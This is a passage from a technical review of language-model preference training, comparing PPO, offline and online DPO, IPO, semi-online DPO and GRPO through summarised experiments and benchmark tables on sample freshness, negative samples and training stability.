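PPO could also fail badly after a small change to its training prompts. In runs starting from Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the 70B reward model averaged 65.8. When Ivison and colleagues added more mathematics and coding prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the supervised starting model. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points.

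### Fresh samples and downward pushes

Tajwar and colleagues tested separately whether a method benefits from sampling its own responses and from making some responses less likely. They gave language models artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on response length, so they could control which responses were best. In one task, the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference model rarely wrote. In another, it was of average length, about 203 tokens. A third task also rewarded short responses, but most of its preference data consisted of unusually short ones.

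To vary how fresh the samples were, they ran PPO with the same number of samples per gradient step but generated the samples in batches of 64 to 256. With larger batches, later steps used older samples. To test the downward push, they compared offline DPO with supervised training on the preferred responses alone.

| Best response | Fresher samples in PPO | DPO over preferred responses only | Online DPO over PPO |
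|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Better | Better | Better |
| Average length | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| Shortest, with skewed data | Much better | Better | Better |

When the reference model already wrote good responses often, the choice of method hardly mattered. When it didn't, fresh samples and negative samples each helped, and online DPO used both. It learned faster than PPO and reached a better result, although both methods sampled from the policy and used a learned reward model. So PPO's usual advantage over offline DPO doesn't necessarily come from its loss. Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO won't always do better. The reward in this comparison also depended only on length, which is much simpler than human preferences.

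Reusing samples had a different effect from using old ones. PPO did as well with eight gradient steps per sample as with one. A simpler method that imitated the best of several samples improved with two steps and then got worse. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's ability to tolerate reuse to its clipping.

Negative samples also helped on ordinary preference data. DPO beat training on preferred responses alone with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses became more likely. It also did so with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, even though the preferred responses became less likely. Likelihood displacement had also accompanied a better model in the Baichuan2 runs.

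### One loss, online and offline

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss throughout. The offline version trained on fixed pairs labelled by a larger model with 11 billion parameters, which substituted for human judgement. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on the fixed pairs. The offline policy therefore learned from the true preferences, while the online policy learned from an approximation of them. The offline runs also had a wider search over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths.

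Online training still did better on all four datasets, both at a given KL divergence and in peak performance. The gap was large for summaries and helpful dialogue, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

A second experiment tested whether online training performed better only because it saw more varied responses. The researchers saved every labeled pair from an online run and shuffled the pairs into a fixed dataset. In the original order, training on these pairs would reproduce the online run. In random order, the result was usually little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did no harm at first, but heavier shuffling did. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where even fully shuffled data came close to online training.

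The shuffled run used the same responses and the same preference model's labels, so neither can explain the gap on the other datasets. Shuffling changed how likely each response was when the policy trained on it. The policy now trains on some responses before it would plausibly generate them, and lowers the probability of others long after it has stopped generating them.

A related test replaced IPO with supervised training on the winning response of each pair, which uses no negative samples. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three datasets, but shuffling no longer made much difference. This suggests that badly timed negatives cause part of the damage under IPO, although the two losses also change the policy by different amounts.

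Offline IPO barely improved the starting model when both responses in every pair came from a fully trained online policy, even though those responses were high quality. It did better when at least one response came from the starting model. A larger difference in quality within each pair didn't help by itself.

The offline policies ranked responses more accurately than the online policies but wrote worse answers. They ranked 60–70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while the online policies did no better than chance. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy hardly predicted win rate, so the reward-model curves in *3D-Properties* are weak evidence of the quality of DPO's output. The gap between online and offline policies narrowed only slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

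Tang and colleagues didn't run PPO, because they saw no clear way to use its loss offline. Their results explain a disadvantage of training on fixed data, as plain DPO does, but they don't show that PPO's loss is better.

### Semi-online DPO and GRPO

If slightly stale samples do no harm, a method can save time by refreshing them only occasionally. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by varying how often the model that generates responses received the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with an automatic answer checker, and on users' requests with a learned reward model. GPT-4o judged the answers on Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following.

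| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | – | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 54.3 |

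In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step. Offline DPO did worse, even though the starting model had generated all of its pairs. Its negatives were on-policy at the beginning, so the gap must have arisen as the policy moved away from them. Neither side of the comparison used a learned reward model.

GRPO and online DPO performed nearly equally in mathematics. In instruction following, GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard and online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. Refreshing DPO every 10 steps gave 82% on AlpacaEval 2.0, close to the 83% of fully online training, but did clearly worse on Arena-Hard. The GRPO runs made one update per batch without an importance ratio, so they don't test whether clipping protects a policy on older samples. The reported errors on the mathematics tests come from sampling 50 solutions per problem and don't measure variation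 between training runs.

Online DPO had stability problems of its own. Training often diverged suddenly until the researchers raised Adam's epsilon, a small constant that limits the optimiser's steps when gradients are close to zero. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable for instruction following, where 32 steps already covered the whole dataset. In mathematics, responses could become much too short if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed. Entropy fell sharply in the online, semi-online and GRPO runs. The offline run showed no such fall, but the measurement used responses that its current policy hadn't written, so it could have missed one.

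Adding a supervised term for the chosen responses, a standard fix for DPO, made no difference in these runs. The log-probability of those responses had not fallen much without it. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one didn't help either, nor did adding the GRPO loss to this version of DPO.

The source of the reward mattered more than these changes to the loss. Online DPO on users' requests, scored only by the reward model, reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a mixture of requests and mathematics problems, with the checker scoring the mathematics, raised accuracy to 57.3% and gave a better Arena-Hard score than training on requests alone. The prompts changed along with the reward, so these gains can't be attributed to the checker alone.

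### What developers use

Published training recipes show what developers find practical, but they don't settle the comparison between the two families. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the early open models trained with DPO, and attribute its popularity to its ease of use. For reasoning, developers moved toward reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Lanchantin and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used GRPO at scale on verifiable tasks and also trained the model on tasks without a checkable answer.

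Both approaches remain in use. Of the recent models mentioned earlier, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 learned from preference pairs, while DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Ling-2.6 used policy gradients.

Either family can be more efficient to train. Offline DPO can reuse one dataset for many runs, whereas GRPO has to generate a group of responses to every prompt. Semi-online DPO falls between them. It saves memory by training on only two responses per prompt, and it can generate the responses for the next several steps in parallel. Parallel generation saves more as models get larger, because generating each response takes more compute.
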